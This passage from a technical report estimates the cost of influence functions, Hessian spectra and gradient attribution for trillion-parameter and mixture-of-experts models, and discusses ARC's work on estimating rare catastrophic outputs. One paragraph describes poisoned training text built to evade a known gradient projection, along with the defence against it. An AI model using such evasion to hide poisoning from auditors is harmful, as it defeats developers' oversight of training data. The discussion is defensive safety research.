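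Memory is a bigger problem. At half precision, 100 Lanczos vectors take up 200 TB, which is 100 times the size of the weights and enough to fill 2,500 graphics processors with 80 GB each. Granziol and Juarev suggest moving some of the vectors to ordinary memory or disk. Successive probes can reuse the same space.

Influence scores require a gradient for every document, which takes as many operations as training did, about 12,000 times as many as Chang and colleagues' search. At 2,048 tokens per document, the corpus has 7.3 billion documents. Heo and colleagues needed 0.247 seconds on one Nvidia B200 chip to compute and compress a gradient for their 32-billion-parameter model. If that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and their examples were about as long as these documents, 10,000 such chips would take 65 days to process the corpus.

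Full gradients for the corpus would take up $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ bytes, too many to store. Records of 16 KB, the size at which EOGP still did well on the 32-billion-parameter model, would take up about 120 TB. But shrinking a 2 TB gradient to 16 KB means compressing it by a factor of 125 million, about 30 times the largest factor Heo and colleagues tried. If the records had to grow in proportion to the model, they would be 500 KB each and take up 3.7 PB in total.

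Once the records exist, a query takes little computation, and most of its time goes into reading them. In a GPT-2 test by Li and colleagues, LoGra spent 96% of its query time loading gradients. A storage system that delivers 100 GB per second could read 120 TB in 20 minutes, and one pass can serve many queries. But the records describe only one version of the model, so further training makes them out of date.

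### Mixture-of-experts models

The largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes one that nearly matches the example above, with a trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Each token uses only 32 billion of the parameters, so training took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a thirtieth of the figure for a dense model.

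The table repeats the calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

| Quantity | Dense example | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Training, or one gradient per document | $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations |
| Spectrum: 10 probes, 100 steps, a million tokens | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ operations | $5.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations |
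| 100 Lanczos vectors | 200 TB | 320 TB |
| 16 KB records for every document | 120 TB | 260 TB |
| Full gradients for every document | $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ bytes | up to $5.2 \times 10^{22}$ bytes |

Computation depends on the active parameters and storage on all of them, so the first falls while the second rises.

Part of the saving in computation is illusory. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. In a sample of a million tokens, the average expert therefore receives only about 18,000, and less-used experts receive fewer. The fewer tokens an expert receives, the noisier its curvature estimate. Giving every expert a million tokens would take 56 million tokens, which would cancel the saving.

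Compression methods that treat each weight matrix separately also need a lot of storage at this scale. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, all but one with experts. With two or more matrices per expert, the model has at least 165,000 expert matrices. EOGP stores a two-byte scale for each, so a document that reached every expert would need 330 KB for the scales alone, plus space for the signs. At 2,048 coordinates per matrix, the PCA matrices that all documents share would take up another 165 TB. An adapted version would probably have to pool experts, with a loss of accuracy that is hard to predict.

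### Searching only part of the corpus

Processing a random 1% of the documents takes 1% as much computation and storage, or $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations and 1.2 TB of records in the dense example. This sample is large enough for averages over broad categories of text, like those Matlin and colleagues computed, but it is poor for finding a particular source. A document that appears once in the corpus has a 1% chance of being in the sample. With ten copies, the chance of sampling at least one is about 10%, and with 100 copies it is 63%.

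Filtering works better when the source shares words with the query. If a keyword search picks 100,000 candidates, computing their gradients takes $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so a full pass saves computation only after about 73,000 queries whose candidates don't overlap. But a keyword filter would have missed much of the indirect grammatical evidence that Dai and colleagues found.

A small model could act as the filter instead. Computing gradients for the whole corpus with a billion-parameter model takes a thousandth of the large model's training compute. However, the documents that most influenced the small model may not be the ones that most influenced the large model. Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that a small model would discard passages more abstractly related to the query, which may be the most interesting ones. Scoring a random sample of the rejected documents with the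 large model would give a rough idea of how much the filter misses.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Operation counts assume that the software can supply the separate gradient for each document that influence scores need. Training systems instead sum the gradients over a whole batch. When experts are spread over many machines, the tokens of one document go to different machines, where they mix with tokens from other documents. The system then has to track which document each token came from and combine each document's gradient contributions across machines.

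Low precision causes rounding errors in finite differences, and the problem gets worse as models grow. With a trillion parameters, even a step of 0.001 along a random probe would leave many 32-bit weights unchanged.

The experts in *DeepSeek-V4* use 4-bit weights, which have 16 possible values before scaling. Kimi K3 was also trained with 4-bit rounding from supervised fine-tuning onward, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. The output of a rounded network changes only in jumps as the underlying high-precision weights vary, so its derivative with respect to those weights is zero almost everywhere. Gradients are therefore computed during training as if the rounding step had a slope of 1. A Hessian computed the same way describes a smooth approximation of the network that users run.

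Routing also causes jumps in the gradient, because a tiny change in a router's scores can send a token to a different expert. Finite differences include these jumps and exact differentiation ignores them, so the two methods can disagree even in perfect arithmetic. In a finite difference, a token that switches experts between the two evaluations contributes its jump divided by $2\varepsilon$, which is 500 times the jump for a step of 0.001. Few tokens switch, so the result is noisy. *DeepSeek-V4* avoids the problem in its first few layers, where a fixed rule chooses experts based on the token's identity. Its deterministic software also helps by keeping random variation in the order of operations out of the difference between the two gradients.

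I would expect none of these to be permanent barriers, but training in several stages raises a question of definition.

The developers of DeepSeek-V4 first trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other areas, each by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. They then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the single model generated. This final model was not trained on the specialists' fine-tuning examples, so those examples could affect it only by changing a specialist's parameters and therefore its predictions. An influence score computed from the final model's gradients and curvature does not measure that indirect effect.

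Reinforcement learning departs further from the theory. The influence formula assumes a fixed dataset and a loss that is an average over it. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes an expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[R(x, y)\bigr],$$

where the model itself generates the responses $y$. Changing the parameters changes the data.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. DeepSeek's algorithm compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a group of failures. The first success makes later ones more likely, and without it they might never occur. Researchers can compute scores by treating the recorded responses and rewards as a fixed dataset, but the score of the first success will then leave out the later successes it made possible.

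Computing spectra and Jacobians requires only a finished model and some text, so these questions about training history don't arise. A Jacobian lens already exists for a model with about 950 billion parameters.

### Average errors and rare cases

Safety claims often concern events that almost never happen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment, explains the difficulty in ARC's *Competing with sampling*. Let $M$ be a model and $C$ a detector that gives 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. Developers would like to train $M$ to reduce

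$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[C(M(x))\bigr],$$

the probability of catastrophe on inputs from a distribution $D$. If they test $n$ random inputs and see no catastrophe, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that $p$ is below about $3/n$.

Using knowledge of the model's structure could greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing all three conditions together would take about $10^{18}$.

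An estimate can have a small average error and still be useless. ARC conjectures that, for any network, some method that reasons from the network's structure can match the squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. For a rare event with probability $p$, estimating $p$ from $n$ samples gives an expected squared error of about $p/n$. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below $1/n$, so this useless guess is more accurate than sampling by that measure. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a forum post, makes the same point with a combination lock that almost never opens.

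The methods in this report have the same problem because they average over data. A million tokens is only about 500 documents, so a spectrum computed from them will probably miss a mechanism that one document in a million activates. More random probes would not help, since the mechanism is missing from the matrix itself.

Low-rank approximations can also discard a rare direction that strongly affects the loss. Suppose a trillion discarded directions are all flat except one, which has curvature 1. A random change of length 1 within them raises the loss by $5 \times 10^{-13}$ on average, but a change of the same length along the steep direction raises it by 0.5. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes ruling out such cases with methods borrowed from renormalization, which physicists use to replace fine detail with a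 coarser description while tracking what the detail can still affect. The goal is a guarantee that no change confined to the discarded directions can alter a chosen behaviour by more than a set amount.

Greenspan and colleagues argue that current interpretability tools offer no such guarantee. Their own proposal is a research agenda rather than a finished method, and the bound they consider achievable is probabilistic. They suggest checking it by perturbing supposedly irrelevant directions, such as the tail of a spectrum. The example above shows that random perturbations would be a weak check. Searching for the most damaging direction would be a stronger one, but a search that stops too early can miss serious damage, as Bushnaq and colleagues' shorter search did.

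The theorems on random projection cover even worst-case gradients, but only if the projection is independent of them. Someone who knew the projection in advance could in principle write poisoned text whose gradient the projection maps nearly to zero. Drawing the projection after the data are fixed prevents this.

ARC has made progress on networks much simpler than language models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30% when they were a hundred times too small for sampling to estimate with similar computation. However, the method relies on the weights being random and does not track the structure that training creates.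 According to an ARC researcher's overview of the agenda, the group does not yet fully understand any nontrivial case of turning such structure into better estimates.

### Estimates as a guide to experiments

An estimate without a guarantee can still help researchers choose which documents to test. Suppose one document in 10,000 contributed to an unwanted trait, but 1% of the 1,000 documents ranked highest by a crude influence score did. Testing those 1,000 would find about ten contributors, while testing 1,000 random documents would probably find none. Errors in the score waste some tests but do not invalidate a result that an experiment confirms.

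The experiments can require little compute. In the dense example, one pass of further training on 1,000 documents takes about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, a seven-millionth of the number needed for retraining. But this measures only the effect of training on a document now, which may differ from the effect of having left it out. A more direct test is to remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, which Heo and colleagues could do only because GPT-2 is small.

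This use is compatible with ARC's standards. The ARC overview accepts random choices about which parts of a system to examine closely, as long as nobody assumes that the unexamined parts behave like the examined ones. Developers could easily make that assumption when a search finds no harmful documents. To treat that result as evidence that none exist, they would need to measure how often the score misses harmful documents, for instance by planting documents with known effects before training and counting how many the search finds.
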